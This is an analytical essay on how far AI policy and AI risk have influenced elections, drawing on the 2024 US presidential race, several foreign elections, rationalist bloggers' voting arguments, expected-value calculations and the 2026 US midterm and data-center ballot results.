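In the 2024 US presidential election, AI failed at least two of the three conditions. Few people had reason to think about it in the voting booth, since the nominees hardly mentioned it, and few could have described how Harris and Trump differed on it. It is less clear whether people had real attitudes on the issue. They had fairly stable worries about AI, but probably no settled view on licensing large training runs. AI could meet the two conditions it failed within months if the nominees in a campaign argued about it in public.

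Friedman (2022) gives a reason to expect those arguments to sound hawkish. Drawing on three decades of survey data on defense spending, Friedman argues that presidential candidates use hawkish foreign policies, sometimes more hawkish than voters want, to look like the strong commander in chief that voters value. A nominee who promises to beat China at AI may therefore be trying to look strong, and a good result for that nominee would not prove that voters wanted a race.

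### Elections in other countries

AI or China was more prominent in some other democracies' national elections, but the leading candidates in those elections did not disagree about existential risk.

AI came up often in South Korea's June 2025 presidential election, but only as a source of growth. Both Lee Jae-myung and his conservative rival, Kim Moon-soo, promised heavy investment in it. China came up mostly in attacks on Lee, who had said that South Korea should simply say "xie xie" (thank you) to both China and Taiwan and stay out of their dispute. Lee won by about eight points. The election came six months after a conservative president had declared martial law, which pollsters found weighed heavily with Lee's voters. That effect could have hidden a sizable loss of votes over China, so his win does not show that looking soft on Beijing is harmless.

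Canada's election in April 2025 shows that relations with another country can transform an election for national leader. The Conservatives led by more than 20 points in some polls that January. The Liberals won under Mark Carney after Donald Trump threatened tariffs and talked of making Canada the 51st state, and after Justin Trudeau resigned as prime minister. Surveys during the campaign found that Canadians were preoccupied with Trump and the cost of living. Carney's arrival and his decision to scrap an unpopular carbon tax also helped the Liberals.

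China mattered much less in Canada, even though Carney called it the country's biggest security threat in a televised debate. The Conservatives were hardly friendlier to Beijing, so voters had little to choose between on the issue. On AI, the Liberals promised to build infrastructure and help companies adopt the technology. The American threat was in the news every day, it affected people's jobs, and voters had an opinion about which leader would handle it better. None of this has been true of AI risk so far.

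In Taiwan, China policy is the main division between the parties, and decades of surveys have found that attitudes toward China correlate with party loyalty. Lai Ching-te, whose Democratic Progressive Party rejects Beijing's claim to the island, won the presidency in January 2024 with 40 percent of the vote. The other 60 percent went to two candidates who wanted more dialogue with China. The result does not show majority support for either approach, because Lai won less than half the vote and many supporters of the third candidate, Ko Wen-je, were young people tired of both main parties and worried about wages and housing. AI came up in the campaign as an export business for Taiwan's chipmakers and as a source of fake videos.

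British voters had the clearest choice on AI regulation in July 2024, when Labour promised a binding law and the Conservatives did not. But in surveys, voters mostly named the cost of living, the health service and immigration as the issues that mattered to them. Labour didn't need its AI promise to win after fourteen years of Conservative government, so its large majority is not evidence that people wanted the law. Chinese trade may have influenced Britain's 2016 vote to leave the European Union. Autor and colleagues cite research showing that regions more exposed to this trade voted more strongly to leave, along with studies linking competition from low-wage countries to votes for the far right in France and Germany. As in the United States, these votes were about imports, and the politicians who benefited did not always propose much about China.

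### What the returns leave open

When both candidates say little about a subject, the election results show almost nothing about voters' views on it. Suppose that 3 percent of American voters in 2024 cared about AI above all else, but couldn't tell which nominee would handle it better and split evenly between them. The result would have been the same if nobody had cared about AI at all. Trump's victory therefore doesn't show whether such voters existed, and neither he nor his critics can claim that the country endorsed or rejected repealing Biden's order.

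A clearer disagreement between the nominees would create a different problem, because voters who agree with their candidate may have adopted the view from the candidate. For example, Republican leaders had favored free trade since the 1950s, but by August 2019, 80 percent of Republican voters supported the Trump administration's tariffs. Some must have followed Trump, while others had already disliked trade agreements and may have chosen him partly for that reason. A survey taken afterward can't separate the two groups.

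The tariff study by Autor and colleagues helps separate local interests from loyalty to Trump. In late 2019, people in protected areas supported tariffs more than people in other areas that had voted for Trump at the same rate in 2016. If support had come only from loyalty to Trump, it should have been the same in both. But the gap between a more and a less protected area was only about 1.2 points, so local interests explain at most a small part of the tariffs' popularity.

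Candidates can also change how much their supporters care about an issue. Pew Research Center (2024) found that 82 percent of Trump's supporters called immigration very important to their vote, 21 points more than in 2020. Among the Democratic nominee's supporters, the share fell from 46 to 39 percent. Border crossings rose sharply between the two elections, but both sides had seen the same news, so party must explain much of the difference. AI could divide the parties in the same way if one nominee in 2028 campaigns against superintelligence and the other calls the danger a hoax. Exit polls would then show a strong link between fear of AI and the vote, even if hardly anyone had switched their vote.

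Researchers could detect voters who switch parties over AI by interviewing the same people repeatedly, as Meier and Campbell did in Syracuse, but starting before the nominees have taken clear positions. If someone feared superintelligence in 2026 and leaned toward the party less worried about it, then voted for the other party in 2028, that would be good evidence that they switched because of AI.

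## How voters who put AI risk first have argued about their choice

A few people treat AI catastrophe as a leading reason for their vote and publish their arguments. Most of them write on personal blogs, LessWrong or the Effective Altruism Forum. LessWrong is a forum about reasoning and AI founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for warning that AI could kill everyone. Users of the Effective Altruism Forum discuss how to do the most good with their time and money. These writers are too few and too unusual to represent the electorate, or even the small share of voters who put AI first. Hammond's *The EA case for Trump 2024* describes effective altruists as mostly college-educated, socially liberal Democrats. The writers' arguments are useful mainly because they show how hard it is to choose a candidate based on AI, even for someone who gives the issue enormous weight.

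### Temperament and war in 2016 and 2020

AI policy was hardly an issue between the nominees in 2016, so people worried about AI argued about other dangers. *Yudkowsky vs Trump*, a discussion from just after that election, summarizes Yudkowsky's two reasons for opposing Donald Trump. The first was incompetence. After taking part in a diplomatic simulation, Yudkowsky concluded that keeping nuclear powers out of war takes constant, skilled work. Fifty Republican security advisers, whom he considered experts in that work, had signed a letter condemning Trump's foreign policy. The second was variance, or the spread of possible results. Yudkowsky thought most big departures from the status quo end badly, so he considered a candidate who promises to upend it a poor bet.

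In *Daddy, why didn't you blog about Trump?*, Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who writes the blog Shtetl-Optimized, thought Trump might turn out less bad than Senator Ted Cruz but might also be extremely bad. In *2016 election endorsements and decisions*, Hoffman worried that Trump's remarks about NATO were adding to uncertainty about which countries the great powers would defend, and argued that such uncertainty had contributed to both world wars.

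A Trump supporter in the LessWrong discussion replied that the only serious danger to the United States was nuclear war with Russia, and that Hillary Clinton was more likely than Trump to clash with Russia. He also said that Yudkowsky was judging Trump by the welfare of the whole world, while Trump's voters wanted American prosperity.

The variance argument against an erratic president is weaker for someone who expects the status quo to end in an AI catastrophe. Such a president would mostly make a stable world worse. But if AI companies are already heading for disaster, a president who might do something drastic has some appeal, though drastic action could also increase the danger.

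AI was still marginal to these arguments in 2020. In *My new motto*, Aaronson offered to match up to $2,000 of readers' donations to Joe Biden's campaign or to the Lincoln Project, a group of anti-Trump Republicans. He was worried about the election for its own sake, and *Will He Go book review* (2020) quotes his view that a crisis over a contested election was at least as plausible as an AI "Singularity," a sudden transformation of the world by AI.

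### The cases for Harris and Trump in 2024

By 2024, many of these writers thought the next president might be in office when companies built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people. *Why the 2024 election matters*, a LessWrong post by volunteers, many of them from AI safety circles, argued for Kamala Harris. The volunteers could not say which nominee took AI risk more seriously, and their argument depended more on character than on AI policy. Among traits that might matter in such a period, they rated Harris higher on caution, competence, respect for democratic norms and willingness to listen to worried advisers, and Trump higher on getting projects done and willingness to take steps that other politicians would consider unthinkable.

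The economist Samuel Hammond argued for electing Trump. He had served on the AI policy committee of Project 2025, a conservative plan for a second Trump term, and reported that the committee took AGI and its risks seriously. Much of his essay concerned drug prices, housing, taxes and immigration, but he thought the president's response to AGI could matter more than all of them. He argued that the danger was still mostly theoretical, and that a party guided by ideology could act on such a danger more easily than one that answers to interest groups. He expected Democrats to focus on bias and discrimination.

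Hammond's best example was Operation Warp Speed, the Covid vaccine program that the first Trump administration started without any lobby asking for it. Trump had signed an order on faster production of flu vaccines in September 2019, before the pandemic, which is some evidence that Republicans could prepare for a danger in advance. But Operation Warp Speed began only after Americans had started dying of Covid.

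Hammond wanted a president who would win the race with China to build AGI. He argued that if the first country to build it had even a modest chance of gaining a decisive advantage, that country had to be the United States. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed him for The Cognitive Revolution's *AI Under Trump?*, opposed Trump partly because of US-China relations. He wanted a president who looked for gains both countries could share and might make the race less dangerous. The experiment on hawks and doves described earlier suggests another argument for Trump, that a president with a tough reputation can seek a deal with Beijing with less political damage.

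Some readers disputed whether democracy should matter to a voter who puts AI risk first. One commenter on the LessWrong post argued that an autocratic government could stop AI more easily because fewer people would need convincing. Those defending the post replied that the president might have great power over how AGI was developed, which made a power-hungry one especially dangerous. The reply seems stronger, because an autocrat who can halt AI can also race ahead with it, and voters can't remove him if he chooses badly.

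Writers concerned about AI did not always give it as the main reason for their vote. Scott Alexander, who often writes about AI risk on his blog Astral Codex Ten, endorsed Harris for swing-state voters. According to the long quotations in *Scott’s 2024 anti-Trump endorsement begs the question (and does little else)*, his main fear was that each party would break more democratic norms in response to the other. His critic objected that he had assumed Trump was the worse offender without showing it. In *A Harris presidency Is the only way to stay ahead of AI* (2024), a column reprinted in the Oman Observer, the *New York Times* columnist Thomas L. Friedman gave AI more weight, calling Harris's fitness to handle AGI "a key reason" for his endorsement.

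### Predictions and results

*Three Months In, Evaluating Three Rationalist Cases for Trump* compared Hammond's essay and two other arguments for Trump with the administration's early record. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, had hoped that technology leaders would reinvigorate the government. Richard Hanania, a political writer whose priority was economic growth, had expected tariffs to rise only moderately. The table adds the events of 2026 and the main predictions from the case for Harris.

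| Prediction before the 2024 vote | What happened |
|---|---|
| Hammond: Trump's team takes AGI and its risks seriously | Trump repealed Biden's order on his first day, and in September 2026 called warnings about AI a hoax |
| Hammond: Trump will focus on building AI before China | He did, but also agreed to a dialogue with Beijing |
| *Why the 2024 election matters*: Trump will repeal Biden's AI order | He did |
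| *Why the 2024 election matters*: Harris would manage relations with China better | Unknown for Harris; Trump opened an incident channel but agreed no limits on AI |
| Ngo: technology leaders may reinvigorate Washington | Vivek Ramaswamy left the administration's cost-cutting office right away, and Elon Musk was due to leave within months |
| Hanania: tariffs will be bad but bearable | By April 2025 he called voting for Trump "a mistake" |

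Hammond's inside knowledge of the committee did little to help him predict what Trump would do about safety rules. By the spring of 2025 Hammond conceded that "we've been mostly sampling from the left tail," meaning the worse end of the possible results, but said it was too soon to judge. The writers who favored Harris correctly predicted that Trump would repeal the executive order, which was easy to predict because he had promised to do it. This doesn't prove that Harris would have made AI safer, since her administration might have kept the order and still given in to the companies' lobbying against stronger rules.

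### The chance that one vote decides

Several of these writers justify the effort of voting with an expected-value calculation:

value of a vote = chance that the vote is decisive × difference between the two outcomes

A vote decides a US presidential election only if the voter's state is tied and a candidate needs that state to win the Electoral College. In *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009) calculated the chance of this using state forecasts from a week before the 2008 election. The average was 1 in 60 million, but it was about 1 in 10 million in the states where a vote mattered most.

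*A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024) reproduces a simpler argument by the philosopher Toby Ord, which applies to elections without an Electoral College. Ord assumes only that the probability of each possible result rises to a single peak and then falls. If that peak is a win for the favorite, every result in which the underdog wins is no more likely than a tie. With *n* voters there are about *n*/2 such results, so the chance of a tie is at least the underdog's chance of winning divided by *n*/2. With 150 million voters and a 30 percent chance for the underdog, that is at least 1 in 250 million. A larger electorate lowers the chance of being decisive but also means that the result affects more people.

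To apply the formula to AI, suppose one nominee would make human extinction 1 percentage point less likely. With about 8 billion people alive, electing that nominee would save 80 million lives in expectation. The table multiplies that number by published estimates of the chance that one vote decides the election. The 2016 estimates come from Gelman (2016) and the 2024 estimates from Neyman's *The value of a vote in the 2024 presidential election*.

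| Election and voter | Chance of being decisive | Expected lives saved by one vote |
|---|---|---|
| 2008, average American | 1 in 60 million | 1.3 |
| 2008, New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire or Colorado | 1 in 10 million | 8 |
| 2016, Maine | 1 in 5 million | 16 |
| 2016, Nevada, Wisconsin or Pennsylvania | 1 in 2 million | 40 |
| 2024, Pennsylvania, estimated during the campaign | 1 in 3 million | 27 |
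| 2024, Pennsylvania, estimated a week before the vote | About 1 in 1 million | 80 |

Few people have a better use for an hour than saving eight lives. The calculation ignores future generations, and including them would make the number far larger. But the estimate depends on the 1 percentage point, which is an assumption.

*Why the 2024 election matters* tried to estimate how much the choice between Harris and Trump would change the risk of an AI catastrophe. It put the chance of AGI before 2032 at 25 percent, and the chance of catastrophe if AGI came at 30 percent under Harris and 35 percent under Trump. On these numbers, the risk is 1.25 percentage points higher under Trump (0.25 × 5). The post called the numbers extremely rough and made up. Someone persuaded by Hammond could swap the 30 and the 35 and get an equally strong argument for Trump.

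### When the voter isn't sure who is safer

Suppose a voter in one of the states where a single vote had a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the 2008 election thinks candidate A is probably safer than candidate B. If A is safer, electing A lowers the risk of extinction by 1 percentage point. If the voter is wrong, electing A raises it by either 1 or 2 points.

| Voter's confidence that A is safer | Expected lives saved by voting for A, if a mistake costs 1 point | If a mistake costs 2 points |
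|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8 | 8 |
| 90% | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| 60% | 1.6 | −1.6 |
| 50% | 0 | −4 |
| 40% | −1.6 | −6.4 |

At 60 percent confidence, voting for A saves lives in the middle column but leads to more deaths in the last one. In the last column, the voter still thinks A is more likely to be the safer candidate, but the damage from being wrong is large enough that B is the better choice. This could happen if A's tough rules would probably help a little but might provoke a reckless race with China. Higher stakes don't resolve the doubt, because they multiply the possible gain and harm by the same factor.

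A voter whose estimate is near zero has a reason to abstain or to choose on other issues. *The Swing Voter's Curse* (Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, 1996) showed that when people want the same outcome, a poorly informed voter can do better by leaving the decision to better-informed voters, even if voting takes no time or effort. This result applies fairly well to extinction, which hardly anyone wants, but only if the people who do vote know more about AI policy.

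Some of the arguments depend on where the voter lives. In 2016, Gelman told voters in states such as Maryland and Wyoming to forget about affecting the Electoral College, but he still recommended voting because people would notice the national popular vote. In his 2024 endorsement, available on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast, Alexander said voters in safe states could choose a third party and directed them to a vote-swapping site. In a swap, a third-party supporter in a swing state votes for a major-party nominee, and someone in a safe state votes for the third party in return. Aaronson promoted swaps in 2016 after hearing from the philanthropist Holden Karnofsky. He noted that in Florida in 2000, winning over fewer than 1 percent of Ralph Nader's 100,000 voters would have changed the result.

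### For and against voting on AI alone

The argument for single-issue voting rests on the number of lives at stake. Hammond credits Operation Warp Speed with directly saving about 140,000 American lives, an extraordinary number for any policy. Lowering the risk of extinction by 0.002 percentage points would save 160,000 lives in expectation. On these numbers, even a tiny difference in how two candidates would affect extinction risk from AI outweighs almost everything else they disagree about.

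However, nobody can measure a difference of 0.002 points. In 2024, informed people disagreed even about which candidate was safer. The effects of a cut in health spending are much easier to predict. AI risk is also hard to separate from other issues. A war over Taiwan or the collapse of an alliance could make an agreement on AI impossible, so even a voter who cares only about extinction has to judge a candidate's foreign policy and temperament.

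These arguments are also weak where they rely on candidates' promises. Hammond argued that AI safety was not a partisan issue, citing a poll in which 64 percent of Republicans supported Biden's executive order, but Trump repealed the order. Democrats can disappoint these voters too, as Gavin Newsom did with his 2024 veto. A candidate's record, or a commitment that would be embarrassing to break, is better evidence of what the candidate will do in office than a sympathetic remark on a podcast.

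Voters who rely on a small community for advice may also share its mistakes. The LessWrong post cited a March 2024 survey of 26 experts on AI safety and governance. On average, they expected the future to be 25 percent more valuable if Biden won than if Trump did. The median was only 9 percent, so a few extreme answers had pulled up the average. Such experts often know each other and read the same essays. If the errors in any two of their answers had a correlation of 0.5, the 26 answers would provide about as much information as two independent ones. Hammond similarly complained that effective altruists had absorbed their peers' contempt for Trump, though people on his committee could have been influenced by their own peers too.

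The last objection is that if people worried about AI become a reliable part of one party's coalition, that party can take them for granted and the other has little reason to listen to them. The case for Harris acknowledged that political donations might reduce the community's influence under a Trump administration, but argued that the election was worth the risk. *The US presidential election is tractable* followed the Effective Altruism Forum's guidelines, which asked for more restraint. It argued in nonpartisan terms that a close race was worth trying to influence, and left readers to decide which candidate to help.

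## The 2026 US contests in which AI policy was a campaign issue

The best-known AI safety candidate of 2026 lost a Democratic primary in Manhattan by about 4 points to a rival with much the same AI policy. In November, Democrats who attacked data centers won in several states, but Democrats of every kind did very well that year. These contests are the closest thing so far to a real test of AI as a campaign issue, but they chose legislators and governors, who don't negotiate with Beijing and whom voters usually know less well than presidential nominees.

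### The Bores-Lasher primary

New York's 12th congressional district is so Democratic that the primary winner is almost certain to win the seat. When Representative Jerry Nadler retired, the main candidates were state Assembly members Alex Bores and Micah Lasher, John F. Kennedy's grandson Jack Schlossberg, and the lawyer George Conway.

Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act, which requires developers of the largest AI models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. NOTUS's *This Democratic Primary Will Test if Voters Care About AI* describes it as one of the first state AI safety laws. Bores wanted Congress to tax companies' use of AI, protect children from chatbots and make large developers disclose how they test for safety.

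This made Bores the main target of Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate their spending with candidates. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The network supports light regulation and one set of national rules that overrides state laws. Public First Action, a rival group with money from Anthropic, supports stronger safeguards.

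Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* that Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing Bores, while Public First and other pro-safety groups spent $19 million supporting him. Estimates of Public First's share range from $13 million to $15 million.

On June 23, Lasher won by about 39 percent to 35, with Schlossberg a distant third. In his victory speech he told both AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you," and went on to promise much the same regulation as Bores. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that by October he was calling for "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

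### Why Bores lost

Voters could support AI regulation and still vote against Bores, because his opponent Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on data centers, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*. So Bores claimed that he had done more about AI and would be more effective.

Bores's rival Schlossberg said he was "in the pocket of big tech." Lasher, another rival, said he could handle regulation better than Bores because no big AI company was backing him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit associated with Public First on the condition that the money not go to elections. Few voters would have known about that condition or cared about it.

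Lasher also had advantages unrelated to AI. He had worked for Nadler, and Nadler, Governor Kathy Hochul and former mayor Michael Bloomberg all endorsed him. A super PAC backed by Bloomberg spent $10 million on him, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. He campaigned on housing, the cost of living and his long record in Democratic politics.

Counting Bloomberg's money, outside groups spent about $19 million for Bores and about $18 million for Lasher or against Bores, a more even split than in the AI figures alone. The money probably made both men better known, but it is hard to argue that one side's spending decided the result.

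Supporters of regulation have another account, in which Leading the Future's attacks backfired. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that favors AI safety laws, told Axios that Bores had been in single digits before the network got involved, and that the backlash carried him "within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat." The polls show a steep rise, but Lasher's was at least as steep:

| Poll or result | Lasher | Bores | Schlossberg | Conway |
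|---|---|---|---|---|
| GQR, 500 likely primary voters, published in March | 11% | 11% | In first place | 16% |
| Emerson College Polling, May | 22% | 20% | 11% | 10% |
| AARP, 416 voters aged 50 and over | 32% | 21% | 9% | 13% |
| Result, June 23 | About 39% | About 35% | Third | |

The first row comes from GQR's *Conway Competitive in U.S. House Democratic Primary* (2026), a memo promoting Conway's chances, but GQR had no obvious reason to misstate the other two candidates' shares. When that poll was taken, Leading the Future had been attacking Bores since December, and he was only level with Lasher. Most of his gains came after Public First began spending for him in February. That timing fits ordinary advertising at least as well as a backlash against the attacks. Emerson College Polling had Bores and Lasher nearly tied in May, so the race was close well before the last weeks.

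Older voters seem to have preferred Lasher, who led by 11 points in Siena's poll for AARP (2026), an organization for older Americans. These voters named threats to democracy as their top issue in choosing a candidate. The affordability problems they named most were groceries, at 51 percent, and housing, at 48 percent (AARP's summary does not list AI among them). Lasher made opposition to Trump's party the theme of his victory speech, which matched these voters' top issue.

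The fight over AI probably turned a little-known legislator into a contender, but it did not give voters a strong reason to prefer him to Lasher, who had better connections and a nearly identical position. Similarly, a candidate who makes AI a specialty in the 2028 Democratic presidential primary may gain attention and donations, then lose the advantage if every contender promises audits and a new agency. Support from groups that take AI company money could also be awkward, since most Democratic primary voters want the nominee to refuse it.

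Brad Carson, who chairs Public First, said before the vote that a narrow loss would prove there was political support for regulation. He also advised against reading too much into the result, which was sounder than his claim about a narrow loss.

### Races in which the candidates disagreed

The candidates in Michigan's Senate race disagreed much more sharply about existential risk. The Democrat was Abdul El-Sayed, a former Detroit health official. On October 13 his campaign published *AI Under Control* (Avachat, 2026), which cites odds of up to 10 percent that AI could end humanity within a decade. El-Sayed wanted to freeze the training and release of the most powerful systems until independent scientists certified them as safe, ban superintelligence permanently, and create a cabinet-level agency that could order a shutdown. His campaign accused the Republican, Mike Rogers, of dismissing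 concerns about AI as "fearmongering" while holding investments worth up to $2.6 million in companies that stood to gain from the AI boom.

El-Sayed won with about 52.5 percent of the early count (Arama, 2026, *Mike Rogers Loses to Abdul El-Sayed in the Michigan Senate Race*). His win is not clear evidence of a mandate for a ban on superintelligence. Sledge and Valdez (2026, *Abdul El-Sayed Wins Senate Seat With Pro-Palestine Campaign*) attribute his success to affordability and his opposition to US support for Israel. He was also defending a seat that Democrats already held, in a year when they won a Senate race in Kansas for the first time since 1932, and he released the plan only three weeks before election day.

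El-Sayed's race is better evidence for the narrower claim that a candidate can call for a pause and a ban, explicitly citing the risk of human extinction, and still win a swing state in a good year for his party. Some strategists would have doubted that in 2024. A presidential candidate cannot learn from the race whether the position gained or lost votes, because nobody knows what share El-Sayed would have won without it.

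Two Republican primaries in Utah, held on the same day as New York's, offer mixed evidence. Doug Fiefia won his state Senate primary after refusing to drop an AI transparency bill under White House pressure. He campaigned openly against AI super PACs and wealthy technology executives. His win suggests that a Republican can defy Trump on AI and still win, at least where the voters know him. In a US House primary, however, Karianne Lisonbee attacked Representative Blake Moore over a huge proposed data center and lost. Moore had declined to oppose the project. He stressed its importance to national security and asked for local control over water.

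Most of the general election races in which AI came up were about data centers. *What we just witnessed was an AI earthquake* (Curi, 2026) reports that Gina Hinojosa beat Texas Governor Greg Abbott after promising to keep a moratorium on building them until the state passed rules on water, electricity and property rights. In South Carolina, Annie Andrews beat Senator Darline Graham, whom she called "Data Center Darline." Colorado's 8th district elected Manny Rutinel, a sponsor of the state's pioneering AI law, which mainly addressed discrimination by automated systems. Voters could have supported any of these winners without considering superintelligence.

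### The super PACs' record

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats during the cycle, according to a count cited in Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). White's *Election results* tracks spending by the AI and cryptocurrency industries together and finds that it met its goal in the primaries for 80 of 88 seats.

Most of those wins are weak evidence of influence. A group that backs only candidates with a 95 percent chance of winning will win about 95 percent of its races even if its money has no effect. AI super PACs mostly support incumbents, as Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg. White's figures may reflect the same habit, since the money succeeded in 91 percent of the seats but only 72 percent of the dollars went to the winning side. The networks did worse where they spent more, and the Bores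 race was the most expensive, accounting for $21.3 million of the $50.7 million that the two networks spent in primaries, by Sledge's count.

The AI super PACs mostly avoided close races in the fall. By late October, only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million to support Graham in South Carolina, and she lost.

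Most Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races also lost. Public First called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation, but it had backed some of the defeated Republicans itself. Voters turned against Republicans that year, and most of those in close races would have lost no matter who paid for their advertising. The networks' losses in close races, like their wins in safe ones, are therefore weak evidence of voters' views on AI.

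The ads often had nothing to do with AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analyzed more than 300 online video campaigns. Leading the Future funded an ad that praised a Utah Democrat for fighting Trump's MAGA movement and another that called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior." Groups funded by Public First also praised or criticized Trump depending on the audience. Voters won over by such ads were not choosing a candidate because of AI.

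Leading the Future had reason to avoid talking about AI, because most voters want more regulation. Public First took the more popular position but still talked mostly about other subjects. Its strategists presumably thought other messages would win more votes, as one would expect if many people favor AI safety but few vote on it.

Super PACs may also be trying to influence politicians more than voters. Kovacevich thinks Leading the Future wanted legislators to fear its money, while Public First wanted them to count on its help. If so, legislators had less reason to fear Leading the Future by the fall. Hashim and Irwin report that it received no new donations in the third quarter and that Brockman had withdrawn a $25 million gift after OpenAI employees objected. Leading the Future even spent $200,000 on Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican who had co-sponsored a bill requiring kill switches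 for AI systems.

Public First also had trouble claiming a victory, since it spent the most on a candidate who lost. Guardrails Alliance, which favors regulation, and Tomorrow Together, a Democratic group, were more direct and ran ads attacking candidates' records on AI, according to *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026). Their races would be more informative than those of the two large networks if a researcher could separate the ads' effect from the national trend.

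### Forty-one votes on data centers

On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 local questions about data centers, and the side opposing development won 40. They approved 27 measures that restricted data centers or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have supported construction or made it easier, as Mills reports. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for data centers and other projects.

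Ohio had 21 of the ballot questions on data centers and Illinois had seven (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Voters in the Ohio communities of Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts of power. Granville, Piqua and several other Ohio communities banned all data centers. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists energy bills, land use and the economic effects of AI among voters' concerns.

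A referendum question on data centers has no party label and isn't tied to other issues such as health care and immigration. In the model described earlier, this leaves only the voter's opinion of data centers, so even someone who gives the issue very little weight will vote according to that opinion.

Party mattered much more when the same voters chose candidates. Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas in the votes on data centers. But CBS News found that most Republicans opposed a new data center in their area and still voted predominantly for Republican candidates. About three-quarters of all voters were opposed, so Democrats would have won about that share of the vote if they had been the only party against data centers and everyone had voted on that question alone.

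The 41 communities were not a random sample either, because such questions tend to reach the ballot where a project has already caused a dispute. But opposition is broad in Ohio as a whole, where 71 percent favored a temporary ban on new construction in an October poll by Bowling Green State University.

A town also gives up less by refusing a data center than the country would by limiting AI. People in Granville lose tax revenue and some jobs, but they can still use chatbots that run on computers elsewhere. A cap on training would limit the technology itself, and opponents would say that it helped China, which is hard to argue convincingly about one site in Ohio.

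About half of American states let citizens put questions on the statewide ballot. A state initiative on superintelligence would test voters' views of existential risk more directly than any candidate's race, though it would face much better-funded opposition than most town measures do. Measures aimed at the technology industry can fail despite public anger at it. On election night, Californians appeared to have rejected a tax on billionaires that technology executives had spent heavily to defeat.

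### Did AI shape the midterms?

Carson called the results "an AI earthquake," and several news organizations reached a similar conclusion. In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) writes that opposition to data centers helped shape key races. Democrats aired ads against technology companies or data centers in more than 130 races for Congress and governor, according to an analysis quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026).

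Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) tried to measure the effect. It had rated every member of Congress from AI skeptic to AI booster, and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost by the time of publication were boosters. It also counted two of five defeated Republican senators as boosters, but gave the share as 60 percent rather than 40.

The House figure doesn't show whether supporting data centers hurt candidates, because Newsweek didn't compare how often boosters and skeptical Republicans lost in equally competitive districts. Republicans tend to support data centers, and the losers were Republicans. If 80 percent of the Republicans in competitive districts were boosters, then on average 12 of every 15 losers would be boosters, even if no voter cared about AI.

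Curi points out that Democrats beat incumbents in Ohio, Wisconsin, Arizona and Pennsylvania after running ads about the incumbents' votes to override state AI laws. This is somewhat better evidence, because the voters at least heard about AI. But groups aim such ads at incumbents who already look beatable. The right test would, like the research on tariffs, compare the change in the vote between similar districts with and without the ads.

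NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) reports a Hart Research poll in which Democrats had a 21-point advantage on AI data centers among battleground voters. Climate Power, the advocacy group that released the poll, wants Democrats to run on the issue. Even if the number is right, it measures which party voters prefer on data centers, and many of those voters already preferred Democrats on most issues.

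Post-election polls, in which hardly anyone named AI as their top issue, support the opposing reading, as does the size of the Democratic victory. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Democrats flipped at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts. They won both where data centers were a large issue and where they weren't. CBS News concluded from its exit polls that economic issues had hurt Republicans, much as they had helped Trump in 2024.

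This reading is more accurate for votes for candidates, because voters' anger about prices and Trump is enough to explain nearly all of the results. Data centers probably helped Democrats by adding to that anger. Larry Huynh, a Democratic consultant who works on AI, told Newsweek that voters also resented the tax breaks that data center builders received. Anger about data centers may have decided a very close race, but nobody has shown which one.

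AI as an issue also affected politicians' behavior. Governors Greg Abbott of Texas and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania both became more skeptical of data centers as the election approached. Leading the Future retreated to safe seats, and Republicans in Congress introduced a bill to protect customers from paying for data centers' power lines. Politicians often change position to avoid losing votes, so an issue can change policy without deciding an election. That could happen with existential risk before 2028 if contenders expect voters to care about it soon.

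### How much of it concerned catastrophe or China

Very little of the campaign concerned human extinction. Spending on political ads had passed $11 billion by the start of November, according to Koltai. Newsweek reports that Democrats and their allies spent $140 million on ads against data centers, a little over 1 percent of that total, and the ads it describes were about electric bills and favors to corporations. Bores, whose law was aimed partly at disasters, told NOTUS before the primary that people would care about AI because a chatbot might harm their child's mental health.

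El-Sayed was the main exception, and even he tied AI to jobs and affordability. Senator Jon Ossoff, who had called for an AI treaty in September, won re-election in Georgia by a wide margin. In his victory speech he attacked technology executives who "dig bunkers for themselves" while warning that AI risks human extinction. His call for a treaty does not seem to have hurt him much, but he was an incumbent in an excellent year for his party.

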